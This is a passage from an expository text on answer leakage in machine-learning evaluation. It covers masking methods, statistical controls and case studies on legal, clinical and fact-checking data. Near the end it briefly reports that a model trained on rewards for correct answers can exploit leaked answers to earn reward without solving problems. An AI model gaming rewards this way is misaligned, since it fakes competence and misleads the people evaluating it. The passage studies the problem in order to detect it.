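A transcript can also provide evidence that the agent used what it found. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's provisional answer at the step where a leak occurred with its answer at the next step. They report that agents were right more than 95% of the time once they had retrieved the answer, however hard the benchmark. But in their results for one group of 22 MedXpertQA questions, the main agent got only 16 right, even though the detector judged that it had fetched a page with the answer for each one. In the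 other six, either the agent didn't adopt the answer or the detector was wrong about the page.

Reviewers can also check the reasoning in a transcript, but they will miss a leaked answer that the model used without mentioning. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, when models received complete records, 1,622 of 5,700 failure tags (28%) were for claims that the evidence at the time did not support, compared with 627 of 4,321 (15%) when they received the evidence in steps.

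### Finding an answer is not proof of use

The scan, the field-only test and pointwise usable information all show what a model could have used, but not whether it did. Ovcharov makes this point about scans, and adds that agreeing with a scan doesn't necessarily mean a model is looking up names. If a scan and a model each get 66 of 100 cases right, they may be right about different cases, and even where they agree, the model may have reached the answer another way.

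Looking inside the model doesn't settle whether it used a leaked answer either. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read answers from the internal activity of language models as the models worked on logic problems. For one model, on problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, the probe recovered the correct answer 83% of the time, while the model's own scoring of the three possible answers was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Finding the resolution code in a model's internal activity with a probe would show that the model had read the code, but not that the code had affected its diagnosis.

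Attribution and transcript review give better evidence that a model used a leaked answer, because both examine what the model did with its input. But SHAP only estimates a word's influence, and an agent that changes its answer after opening a page may have been about to change it anyway. To get stronger evidence, the auditor has to change the input and run the same model again, either with a wrong resolution code on the shop's ticket or with the code masked.

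## How leaked answers are masked, and where masking fails

The resolution code on the shop's ticket is easy to blank because it has its own field. The narrative is harder to mask because the sentence that gives the cause also says when payments failed, which the engineer knew at 02:20 and the model should be allowed to read. Researchers have five main ways to remove the cause and keep the time.

| Method | Before | After |
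|---|---|---|
| Delete the words | "Card payments failed from 02:00 because the payment service's certificate had expired. Renewed it at 03:10." | "Card payments failed from 02:00. Renewed it at 03:10." |
| Replace them with a placeholder | The same narrative | "Card payments failed from 02:00 because the payment service's XXXX had XXXX. Renewed it at 03:10." |
| Drop the field | "Card payments failing since 02:00." Resolution code: expired certificate. | "Card payments failing since 02:00." |
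| Rewrite the text | The same narrative | "Card payments stopped working at 02:00 and started again at 03:10." |
| Rebuild the input from records stored by 02:20 | The same narrative | "Card payments failing since 02:00." Log, 02:00:03: "Handshake failed, certificate has expired." |

Deleting the answer from the ticket still leaves "Renewed it", which is a clue because few things in a payment system need renewing. Replacing the answer with a placeholder leaves the same clue and also shows the model where the answer was.

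Dropping a field works well when only that field contains the answer. Ovcharov found that every Lithuanian court decision in *Multi-Legal-Bench* came with a header from the court's web portal that stated the type of case. Without the header, only 58 of 1,000 documents still leaked the answer in this way, and the no-model scan fell from 75% to 49%. Jain used a similar measure for coding agents by sealing the code history.

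Rewriting can remove "Renewed it", but the rewriter has usually read the answer. Nearly half of the filtered summaries that Zhu and colleagues made with a language model still contained a diagnosis word. Rewriting can also add such words. When the same team had a model turn 1,635 presentation-time records into narratives, the number containing a diagnosis term rose from 450 to 531, although they had instructed the model not to mention or imply a diagnosis.

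Rebuilding avoids editing altogether, but it requires records saved at the time. Only about 60% of the hospital admissions that Zhu and colleagues studied had a triage record. Lu and Setiawan, who rebuilt the evidence for fact-checking, kept an undated web page only if a web archive had copied it before the claim was made. A later copy doesn't show whether the page existed before the claim. A rebuilt ticket also keeps the log line about the certificate, which someone who holds the ability view would still have to mask.

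Many benchmark makers combine these methods. Ning and colleagues removed the title, abstract and conclusion of each case report from their questions on rare diseases, replaced the disease's name and known aliases with a placeholder, and blanked the captions of figures and tables. They kept the name in questions that ask for a treatment plan, where it is evidence rather than the answer, presumably because a doctor who plans treatment already knows the diagnosis.

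### Court decisions without the label names

*Multi-Legal-Bench* takes its labels from the public registries of five countries, and a court decision usually states the same facts in its heading. A Polish judgment, for example, is headed "wyrok" ("judgment"). Ovcharov's scan beat the majority baseline in six of the twelve usable tasks. It did best on the Dutch judgment-form task, where the model has to tell a court's ruling from an advisory opinion.

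For these six tasks, Ovcharov listed the names of the possible answers in all their grammatical forms and replaced each one in the documents with a placeholder. On the Dutch task, the mask also covered the court's code in the case number. Ovcharov cut each document to length before masking it, so the masked and unmasked versions covered the same stretch of text. The mask removed 6 to 10 names per document on average. Nine models then answered the same questions with and without the names.

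| Task | Scan, before and after masking | Median change across models (points) | Largest drop (points) | Change for Claude Sonnet 5 (points) | Gap between best and worst model, before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 96% to 51% | −15.6 | 47.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 to 47.6 |
| French court type | 84% to 33% | −1.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 to 7.5 |
| French judgment form | 45% to 17% | −13.9 | 30.1 | −0.8 | 23.3 to 43.1 |
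| Polish judgment form | 66% to 33% | −8.3 | 11.6 | −0.8 | 6.7 to 13.5 |
| Czech judgment form | 56% to 46% | −15.5 | 26.0 | −4.2 | 37.7 to 46.4 |
| Lithuanian case type | 49% to 25% | −14.8 | 27.2 | +0.9 | 25.7 to 45.4 |

Eight of the nine models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on at least four tasks. On Dutch judgment form, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, hardly better than guessing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within a point of its original score on five tasks and lost 4.2 points on the sixth.

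The scan poorly predicted how much accuracy the models would lose under masking. It got 84% right on the French court-type task, yet masking lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points. On Polish judgment form, the models had beaten the scan by only a few points. In an earlier version of the paper, Ovcharov took this as a sign that they were looking up the names. But after masking, the scan got only 33% right, while the models still got 57% to 71%. Ovcharov now thinks the models make errors on this task because it is hard to tell a plain judgment from a judgment with reasons.

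Masking also changed which models came first. With the names in place, Qwen3 235B scored highest on French judgment form and Mistral Large 3 on Lithuanian case type. Without the names, Claude Sonnet 5 led both tasks, by 8.8 and 7.1 points. The leaked names had hidden this difference by raising the weaker models' scores. For a clerk who sorts complete decisions, though, the unmasked scores better predict how a model will perform, because the headings will always be there.

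### How far to trust those drops

To check the mask, Ovcharov ran the scan again on the masked text. Its score fell to about the majority baseline or below on all six tasks. This check is useful for finding mistakes in the masking program but weak for anything else, because the scan searches for much the same names that the mask removes. The scan also seems to have found a few remaining names, since it scored 17% on French judgment form and would have matched the majority baseline of 21% if none were left.

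Each model answered the same documents twice, so Ovcharov could compare the two runs with McNemar's test. The test ignores documents on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. Suppose that masking 100 tickets turns 12 right answers into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into right ones. If masking made no difference, each of these 15 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

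2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 0.035

where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 15 changes can go in the rarer direction.

A result of 0.035 would usually count as significant from a single test. But nine models on six tasks make 54 tests, and two or three of those would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. Ovcharov applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest result with 0.05/54, the next smallest with 0.05/53, and so on until one fails. Of the 54 drops, 39 passed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, lost 5.6 points on Polish judgment form, and the chance of a split that uneven was 0.010. After correction the figure was 0.15, so this drop is not among the 39.

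Some of the losses have more to do with how the models phrased their answers. Ovcharov's scoring program reads only the first line of a response. Without a label name in the text, Haiku more often wrote a paragraph where the prompt had asked for one word. On the Lithuanian task, 226 of its 997 answers ran over several lines, up from 89. If all 137 extra paragraphs would otherwise have counted as right, format would explain about 14 of the 18.7 points Haiku lost. Format can't explain Haiku's 33-point drop on the Dutch task, where nearly all the answers stayed on one line. Scoring rules had a larger effect in an earlier version of the benchmark, which marked the Czech answer "usnesení" as wrong because its answer list had no accents. This lowered some models' scores by as much as 90 points.

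Ovcharov deliberately left in clues that suggest an answer without naming it. The Dutch metadata, for example, still name the Procurator General's office, which writes every advisory opinion in the task. Ovcharov believes that the models that still scored well after masking used this clue, but the paper reports no test with it removed. If he is right, Claude Sonnet 5's 99.9% on the masked Dutch task shows that it knows which office writes advisory opinions, and is weak evidence of how well it reads a legal argument.

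For this reason, Ovcharov treats a masked score as an upper bound on what the task measures beyond looking up names. The bound holds only if the mask did no other harm, but it may have. The French list includes "appel", which also means an appeal, so the mask probably hid parts of the history of some cases. The paper also doesn't report a run with the same number of unrelated words masked, so it is hard to tell how much of the weaker models' drop in score came from the missing names and how much from the odd symbols in the text.

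### Masking every number

A mask that removes too little leaves the answer in place, which can be a reason to remove more than necessary. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* deliberately replaces every number in the case descriptions with a fixed character, to hide the numbers of the laws that its models had to name. The researchers had considered masking only the numbers of laws, but courts write these in so many ways that any rule would miss some.

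The masking also removed dates, sums of money and measurements. The researchers argue that such details rarely matter for this task, but one of their own examples suggests that they sometimes do. In it, a man complained about the conditions in which Russia had detained him before removing him from the country. He had shared a cell of 8.7 square metres with five others, and the toilet was 40 centimetres from the nearest bed. The model has to decide whether the ban on inhuman treatment applies. Masking the digits removes the size of the cell but leaves the number of cellmates, which is spelled out in words.

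The researchers ran their models only on the masked text, so the effect of this masking on their scores is unknown. Their trained model reached a macro-F1 of 0.355 on the Indian dataset and 0.763 on the European one. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over all the laws.) The best models from other groups reached 0.389 and 0.781, but the researchers could not tell whether those groups had masked the numbers. The other models may be better, they may have used the leaked numbers, or the masked model may have done worse because it lacked the dates and measurements. Running the same model on the original text would have shown the combined effect of the leak and the lost evidence. Masking only the numbers of laws, by hand, in a few hundred cases could have separated the two effects.

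Even after this masking, some inputs reveal the answer. A description of a man's trial for murder points to section 302 of the Indian Penal Code, which sets the punishment for murder.

Masking may also remove information that a user would have. In one Indian case, the police registered a complaint under sections 498A, 506B and 324. The researchers write that a real description would never contain such numbers before a court has discussed the case. But the police normally register a complaint before any trial, so a lawyer on the case would probably have seen the list. The list also didn't fully match the labels for that case, which include section 406 and leave out 506B.

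### When the placeholder becomes a clue

Zhu and colleagues found a different problem while auditing their hospital data. They compared their text classifier's accuracy on the original texts with its accuracy after two kinds of masking.

| Text | Original | Diagnosis terms replaced with a placeholder | Diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style summaries | 0.491 | 0.525 | 0.495 |
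| Discharge histories | 0.559 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

Hiding the diagnosis behind a placeholder made it easier to predict. The team thinks this is probably because doctors name some diagnoses more often than others, and at different points in the text, so the number and position of the placeholders give information about the diagnosis. The same could happen with the shop's tickets. If engineers typically write "certificate" three times in a ticket about an expired certificate but mention a hardware fault only once, a classifier could learn that three placeholders indicate an expired certificate.

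Deletion added no such clue in this test. But the classifier counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it could hardly have detected the break that a deletion leaves in a sentence, whereas a language model might. Choosing placeholders or deletion made little difference to the results of the two language models on which the team compared both methods. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap between the summary and the presentation-time record was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion. For the 14-billion-parameter one, it was 15.3 and 15.4. Neither model had trained on masked records, so neither could have learned what the placeholders meant. The danger from such clues is greatest when somebody trains a model on masked text and then tests it on text with the same mask.

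### Answers that survive

A list of diagnosis names misses other ways doctors refer to a disease. The words that helped the classifier most included "pe" and "clots" for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and "dvt" for a clot in a deep vein. An auditor can add abbreviations like these to the list. "Aphasia", a loss of language that pointed to a stroke, is harder to handle because it describes a symptom that a doctor could have seen at the bedside. Words like this help explain why deleting diagnosis names did not eliminate the gap between hospital texts.

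Stricter masks remove more clues, but each mask can remove only what its list covers. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) reports an audit of 60 written explanations of chess moves, in which researchers tried to hide the move with four different masks. An automatic detector then searched for remaining clues, such as the names of squares or mentions of promoting a pawn. With three of the masks, it still found clues in 34 of the 60 explanations, because those masks left words like "promotion" in place by design. The strictest mask removed everything the detector could recognise. The researchers warn that this does not prove the move was hidden, since a description of the strategy can still narrow the choice to a few moves.

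A model can also infer masked text from the words around it. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* acknowledges this limit of its own mask. Its experiment masked the training notes but not the test notes, so it can show whether this training changes a model's behavior, but not how the model performs when the answers are hidden.

### Evidence lost with the answer

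Lu and Setiawan used masking for a different purpose, to find out whether a model was judging news claims from its memory of how events had turned out. Their experiment shows how masking can make a question unanswerable as well as hide the answer. Software replaced the names in 2,554 claims, and the model had to say whether each claim was true or false without any evidence. One claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. The software mistook the disease for a person's name, so the masked version said that an unnamed place had developed a new vaccine to fight an unnamed person. No fact-checker could have judged that version, but the model was as certain that it was false as it had been that the original was true.

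Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% after masking, but the share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, or from about 345 of the 819 true claims to 107. The model had begun to reject nearly everything, so it also got about 158 more of the false claims right, which offset most of the loss. A program that called every claim false would have been right 67.9% of the time.

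Lu and Setiawan interpret the drop on true claims as a sign that the model had been relying on memory. They tested this with a control model whose training ended before the events, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. Its results moved in the opposite direction. This supports their interpretation, because a mask that merely garbled the claims should have worsened both models' results. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because the two models may also differ in how readily they answer "true".

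Finance researchers have a similar problem when they ask a language model to judge a company's prospects from an old document, because the model may remember what happened to the company. Some replace the company's name with a label such as "FIRM_1", and others also paraphrase the whole text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) examines how this affects the legitimate content, using transcripts of conference calls held after the models' training data ended. The models can't remember the outcome of those calls, so a change in the results is more likely to come from lost or distorted information. Similarly, if an auditor masks tickets that never stated the cause, any fall in accuracy is damage done by the mask.

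### Inputs unlike the training data

Even a mask that removes nothing useful can make a model give wrong answers, because text and images with missing parts are rare in its training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the classifier labelled the patient healthy, although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed the classifier's answers towards "healthy" in general.

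Researchers measure this effect by comparing how often a model gives each answer before and after somebody masks random parts of the input. If p is the share of original inputs that receive a given answer, and q is the share of masked inputs that receive it, then

shift = sum over all answers of q × log₂(q / p)

Suppose a model names each of the shop's four causes for 25% of the original tickets. After someone masks a few irrelevant words in each, it answers "hardware fault" 55% of the time and each of the other causes 15% of the time:

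0.55 × log₂(0.55 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.15 × log₂(0.15 / 0.25) = 0.29 bits

A model that the mask did not disturb would score about zero, but so could a model whose many new errors left the overall shares unchanged.

Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias gets worse as the masked share of the input grows. A mask that replaces a few names in a long judgment should therefore cause less bias than one that replaces every number. The bias also affects SHAP, which removes parts of the text, so an auditor who uses SHAP to choose what to mask may start from a distorted list.

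The proposed remedy is a small correction to the model's output probabilities, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. In a masked control, this could push the model back toward the leaked answer, because that answer may be what it predicted on the original. An auditor using the correction should fit it on inputs with only irrelevant words masked.

### Running a sound masked control

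These failures suggest a procedure that an auditor could follow for the shop's tickets or any similar records:

1. Write down what the model has to work out and when somebody would need the answer. Decide from this which evidence should stay, before looking at any scores.
2. Look for an early version of each record. If there isn't one, drop whole fields where possible and edit the text only where necessary.
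3. List the names of the answers with their grammatical forms, abbreviations, synonyms and codes. Shorten the text to the model's limit first and mask it afterwards.
4. Run the no-model scan again, which should fall to the majority baseline. Then train a field-only classifier on the masked text. If it does better than it did on the original, the mask has added a clue. If it does about as well, the answer has probably survived in other words.
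5. Give the same model the same cases and instructions with and without the mask. Repeat the unmasked run to see how much the answers vary by chance.
6. Add a run in which the mask covers the same number of unrelated words, or apply the real mask to cases that never contained the answer.
7. Count answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers.
8. Compare the runs case by case with a paired test, and correct for the number of tests.
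9. Report the majority baseline, the scan, and the scores before and after masking for several models. Ovcharov recommends using more than one because a single model, such as Claude Sonnet 5, can hide how much the others depend on the leak.

Suppose a model diagnoses 88 of 100 tickets correctly from the original text and 87 when the auditor repeats the run. It gets 84 right with unrelated words masked and 61 with the cause masked. The full drop is 27 points, but about 4 of those would probably have occurred with any mask:

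84 − 61 = 23

The remaining 23 points are the better estimate of the drop caused by removing the masked words. Some of that drop may still come from losing legitimate evidence that shared a sentence with the cause, so the auditor should read the tickets on which the answer changed and check whether an engineer could still have solved them after masking.

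## Whether masking changes a model's ability or only its route to the answer

A 23-point drop after masking suggests that a model was using the cause written in the shop's tickets, but it doesn't show whether training on such tickets kept the model from learning to diagnose faults. Masking at test time doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it can only reveal an ability the model already has. Masking the training data does change the weights, so the model may learn something different.

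### The same model with and without the cue

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who makes a grammatical mistake when tired hasn't forgotten the grammar. Test scores measure performance, and a shortcut can make a model perform better or worse than its ability would suggest.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. On its worst combination, it was right only 38.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier's worst result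 was 94%. A classifier trained on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%.

So the classifier could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without the backgrounds, but it based its answers on the background. Much of that ability may have come from its earlier training on a large collection of everyday photographs.

Language models can also have abilities that a particular test doesn't reveal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that inserting a suitable phrase early in a response made Olmo-3-7B more accurate on mathematics problems without changing its weights. A model that does badly on masked tickets might do better with different instructions.

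### Separating the lost lookup from the damage

Masking unrelated words in the same tickets only partly measures the damage a mask does. The model can still read the cause in those tickets, so removing other evidence makes little difference.

A better check is to mask comparable tickets that never stated the cause, taking out similar amounts of text from similar places. The model needs the evidence in those tickets, so any damage shows up in the score. The auditor then subtracts the drop on these clean tickets from the drop on the leaking ones. In an invented test with 100 tickets of each kind, the results might be:

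| Tickets | Right before masking | Right after masking | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the cause | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| Do not state the cause | 66 | 60 | 6 |

28 − 6 = 22

About 22 of the 28 points come from losing the lookup. Without the damage, the model would have got about 68 of the leaking tickets right (62 + 6), close to the 66 it got on the clean ones. Its ability to diagnose such faults is therefore closer to 67% than to 90%.

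The estimate is rough with so few tickets. If masking turns *b* right answers into wrong ones and *c* wrong answers into right ones, out of *n* tickets, the standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose masking turns 30 leaking tickets from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, while 10 clean tickets go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The standard errors of the two accuracy drops are 4.9 and 3.7 points, which combine to about 6.1. The 95% range for the accuracy lost because the model can no longer look up the cause is about 10 to 34 points. This is enough to show that the model was using the stated cause, but how much it did so remains very uncertain.

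The subtraction also works only if the mask harms both sets of tickets equally. If engineers leave out the cause when it seems obvious, the clean tickets may contain stronger evidence and lose less from the same mask. If the company kept early versions of the tickets that state the cause, the versions from 02:20 make the best clean set.

### Names that bring back an outcome

Lu and Setiawan used a similar subtraction when they masked the names in news claims, but with a control model instead of control cases. Their result concerns contamination, because the answers were in the model's memory, where a name could prompt recall, rather than in its input.

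Masking lowered the share of true claims that the main model, Qwen3-14B, accepted by 29 percentage points. It also lowered the share for phi-4, a second recent model, from 28% to 4%. For the control, GPT-2-XL, the share rose from 39% to 69%. GPT-2-XL's training text dates from no later than December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims.

Lu and Setiawan subtract GPT-2-XL's change from Qwen's and get a difference of 58 percentage points. This subtraction assumes that Qwen would also have become more likely to answer "true" if it had memorized nothing, so the result is twice the drop they set out to explain. Their other comparison, between true and false claims, doesn't depend on that assumption. If masking only made a model answer "false" more often, the probability it gives to "true" should fall by similar amounts on both kinds of claim. The table shows how masking changed this probability for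 each model.

| Model | Change on true claims | Change on false claims | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.279 | −0.089 | 0.190 |
| phi-4 | −0.250 | −0.075 | 0.175 |
| GPT-2-XL | +0.087 | +0.096 | 0.009 |

Masking made the two recent models much worse at telling true claims from false ones, while GPT-2-XL hardly changed. Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the loss to remembered outcomes. That is plausible, but GPT-2-XL had little accuracy to lose, since it was right on 60.6% of the claims, less often than a program that calls everything false. The recent models may also have lost legitimate background knowledge, such as what a named person had said before the claim. A control model of similar size and quality, trained on text that ended just before the claims, could distinguish these two causes.

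The study's other test, with evidence published after the claim, did concern answers in the input. The gain of 6.3 points on AVeriTeC was very uneven. It was 9.0 points for the 1,361 claims with no evidence that Lu and Setiawan could date to before the claim, and 3.1 points for the other 1,152:

(1,361 × 9.0 + 1,152 × 3.1) / 2,513 = 6.3

Hindsight accounts for at most 3.1 points, because the date filter also removed pages without reliable dates that may have been legitimate.

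### What an unchanged score can mean

Suppose two models each name the right cause for 88 of the shop's tickets, both before and after someone deletes the stated cause from them. One works from the pattern of server failures. The other reads "Renewed it", which the mask left in the ticket, and infers that a certificate had expired. Only the first can diagnose faults, but their scores are identical. An auditor could tell them apart by changing "Renewed it" to "Restarted it" and seeing which model changes its answer.

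A score can also stay the same because the mask removed very little. On QuanTemp++, the other fact-checking dataset, filtering out later evidence made almost no difference to the score. But for 70% of the claims, the model received the same five pieces of evidence whether or not Lu and Setiawan applied the date filter, so the result doesn't show that the model would ignore later evidence when given it.

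Finally, a model may ignore one shortcut because it relies on another. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal activity. Including later evidence in training changed its accuracy by only 1 point on AVeriTeC, so it seemed not to use hindsight. They then penalised the classifier for carrying information about how events had turned out, which made it rely less on the language model's memory. As the penalty grew, the advantage from later evidence rose from 1.5 to 9.7 points on true claims. The results varied so much between training runs that only the direction is reliable, but narrowing the classifier's input had a similar effect.

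### What a model learns when the answer is always there

A researcher has to train more than one model to find out whether a leak affects learning. The shop could train one model on tickets with resolution codes and another on the same tickets without them, then test each model with and without the codes. The figures below are invented.

| Training tickets | Accuracy on tickets with codes | Accuracy on tickets without codes |
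|---|---|---|
| With codes | 97% | 41% |
| Without codes | 69% | 68% |

The 68% result shows that the tickets contain more evidence than the first model learned to use, so the 41% in the top row doesn't mean that they contain too little to diagnose most faults. Training with the codes lowered the result by 27 points, although part of that gap may have arisen because the first model had never seen a ticket without a code.

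Older experiments on image classifiers help explain why training with the codes could have this cost. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a network on pictures of coloured shapes in which either the colour or the shape alone was always enough to give the right label. A simple classifier could then read colour from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been before training.

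A model may rely on an easy cue even when a harder one is more accurate. In a test with strings of ones and zeros, Hermann and Lampinen found that a network relied more on an easy cue that was right 80% of the time than on a harder one that was right 90% of the time. A resolution code is both easy to read and nearly always right, so a model should be especially likely to rely on it instead of the rest of the ticket.

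Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often learn the harder feature anyway, as long as the easy one sometimes fails in training. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the task was to name the vehicle. When the digit matched the right answer in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the networks still learned to recognise vehicles well. When the digit always matched, the network relied on it alone. It then got every picture wrong for the worst combination of digit and vehicle, and the vehicle was hard to identify from the network's internal activity. With easier pictures in the bottom half, the internal activity still contained the information needed to identify them, even after training with a perfect match.

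The same experiment shows a problem with blanking a field. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty top half as a 1. A model trained on the shop's tickets might similarly treat a blank resolution code as a sign of a particular cause.

If a network has an ability but doesn't use it, a little retraining may bring it out. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which sets how much weight each feature gets, on a small set of examples in which the shortcut didn't work. On a version of the bird pictures whose training set included some mismatched backgrounds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%. On sentence pairs in which words like "no" hint at a contradiction, accuracy on the worst combination rose only from 65.9% to 74.7%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023),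 in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst results but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

### When the label is the questionnaire

Sometimes no ability remains once the leak is removed. Ben Ammar and Karamti combined the toddler autism-screening data with records for 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults. The toddlers' label follows exactly from the questionnaire score. In the other records, everyone with a positive label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label. The researchers removed the questionnaire in stages and trained new models at each stage.

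| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score, questionnaire answers and personal details | 1.000 |
| Questionnaire answers and personal details | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | 0.766 |
| Personal details without age group | 0.694 |
| Personal details without age or age group | 0.536 |

Removing the questionnaire score made little difference because the models could largely recompute it from the answers. Removing the answers as well changed the task from applying a scoring rule to guessing its result from age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history, so the drop from 1.000 to 0.766 doesn't show that the models failed to learn to recognise autism. None of these figures measures that ability, because the label records the result of a questionnaire, not a clinical diagnosis.

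Even the AUROC of 0.766 for the combined data is partly due to another shortcut. Age group reveals which dataset a record came from, and about 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of the others. Ranking every toddler above everyone else, using no other information, would give an AUROC of about 0.61. When Ben Ammar and Karamti trained and tested models within each dataset, the AUROC was 0.615 for the toddlers and 0.733 for the others. Both are lower than 0.766, so some of the combined score must come from telling the two datasets apart.

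### Retraining a sound model on masked reports

*Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which masking the training data changed very little. Its method, AcuLa, improves models that analyse coughs, breathing and heart sounds. A language model turns the details stored with each recording, often including the diagnosis, into a short medical report. AcuLa then trains the sound model to match its representation of the recording to a medical language model's representation of the report. At test time the sound model receives only the recording, without the diagnosis, but its improvement could still come mostly from the diagnoses in the training reports.

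The team therefore had the reports written again without diagnoses or other revealing terms and repeated the training. Across nine tasks on coughs, breathing and lung sounds, the average AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.782. The largest drop was 0.009, on one of three tests for COVID-19. Training on the same kind of recordings without reports gave an average of 0.715, so masking preserved about 95% of the gain from using reports.

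This is good evidence that the model didn't need the diagnosis words, but weaker evidence that it learned what disease sounds like, because the masked reports still contain symptoms. One lists a new continuous cough, a blocked nose, fatigue and a headache, and such symptoms may be a good guide to who had COVID-19. A field-only test on the masked reports would show how well they predict the diagnosis.

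The mask also seems to have left some labels in the reports. Three of the nine tasks are to predict a person's sex or whether they smoke from a cough. The published examples of masked reports still include the patient's sex, and one includes the fact that she had never smoked. The lack of change on those three tasks (0.003 at most) is therefore weak evidence about the effect of masking.

### Training language models with the answer in view

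Training can also teach a language model to rely on leaked answers. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) lists leaked answers among the loopholes a model can exploit when training rewards it for a correct final answer, since the model earns the same reward whether it solves the problem or copies the solution.

Leaked answers can do harm even if the trained model never sees one in its own input. Developers often teach a model to reason by training it on reasoning that reached the right answer. When a problem is too hard, some show a model the answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* tests the effect of this practice. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 mathematics problems, once without the answers and once with them, and kept only problems for which it reached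 the right answer both times. They then trained a copy of the model on each set of reasoning and tested both copies on new problems without answers.

On MATH-500, the copy trained on reasoning written without the answers was right 95.1% of the time, about the same as the original model (95.2%), while the other copy was right 78.9% of the time. On harder competition problems, the first copy was right 71.7% of the time and the second 44.4%. The second copy also failed to reach any answer on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the first.

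Most of the loss came from asking the model to argue toward a known answer, not from showing it the answer. When the researchers showed the answer but gave more neutral instructions, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to between 0.7 and 1.3.

To find out which examples caused the harm, they separated reasoning that stated the answer early from reasoning that stated it later or not at all. The two groups might have contained different kinds of problems, so for each group they also trained a model on reasoning written for the same problems without the answers. This is the same subtraction as in the ticket example, with every problem appearing in both sets of training data.

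| Training examples | Written without the answer | Written with the answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 points |
| Answer stated later or not at all | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 points |

29.8 − 8.6 = 21.2

Over three training runs, the difference averaged 16.9 points. The researchers then deleted the line that first stated the answer from each example in the early group and trained again. This line was typically about 1.4% of the text, but accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8% without it. The same edit at test time would have had no effect because the test problems contained no answers.

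These models may have learned a bad habit rather than lost the ability to solve the problems. Briefly retraining them on clean reasoning, much as Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer, would help to tell which. Multiple-choice tests might have missed the damage, since the two copies did about equally well on two such tests of knowledge and science.

The result may matter for records written in hindsight. An engineer who writes that payments failed "because the certificate had expired" is also explaining a known answer, and a model trained on such tickets might learn to name a cause before looking at the evidence. Nobody has tested this on incident tickets. The experiment used reasoning written by models, so the effect could be smaller for tickets written by engineers.

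In a newer method called self-distillation, a model (the student) attempts a problem without seeing the solution, and a copy of it that can see the solution (the teacher) scores the attempt word by word. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that in one setting, where the teacher could reason at length and the student answered directly, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved whether or not the teacher saw the solution. The teacher seems to have passed on an ability that the model already had when it reasoned at length.

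Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* from tests on code, science, tool use and mathematics. They found that the gains from self-distillation came largely from overfitting or the transfer of existing reasoning behaviour, and did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. Training with a teacher that knows the answer may even do harm. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which such training made models express less uncertainty and reason worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.
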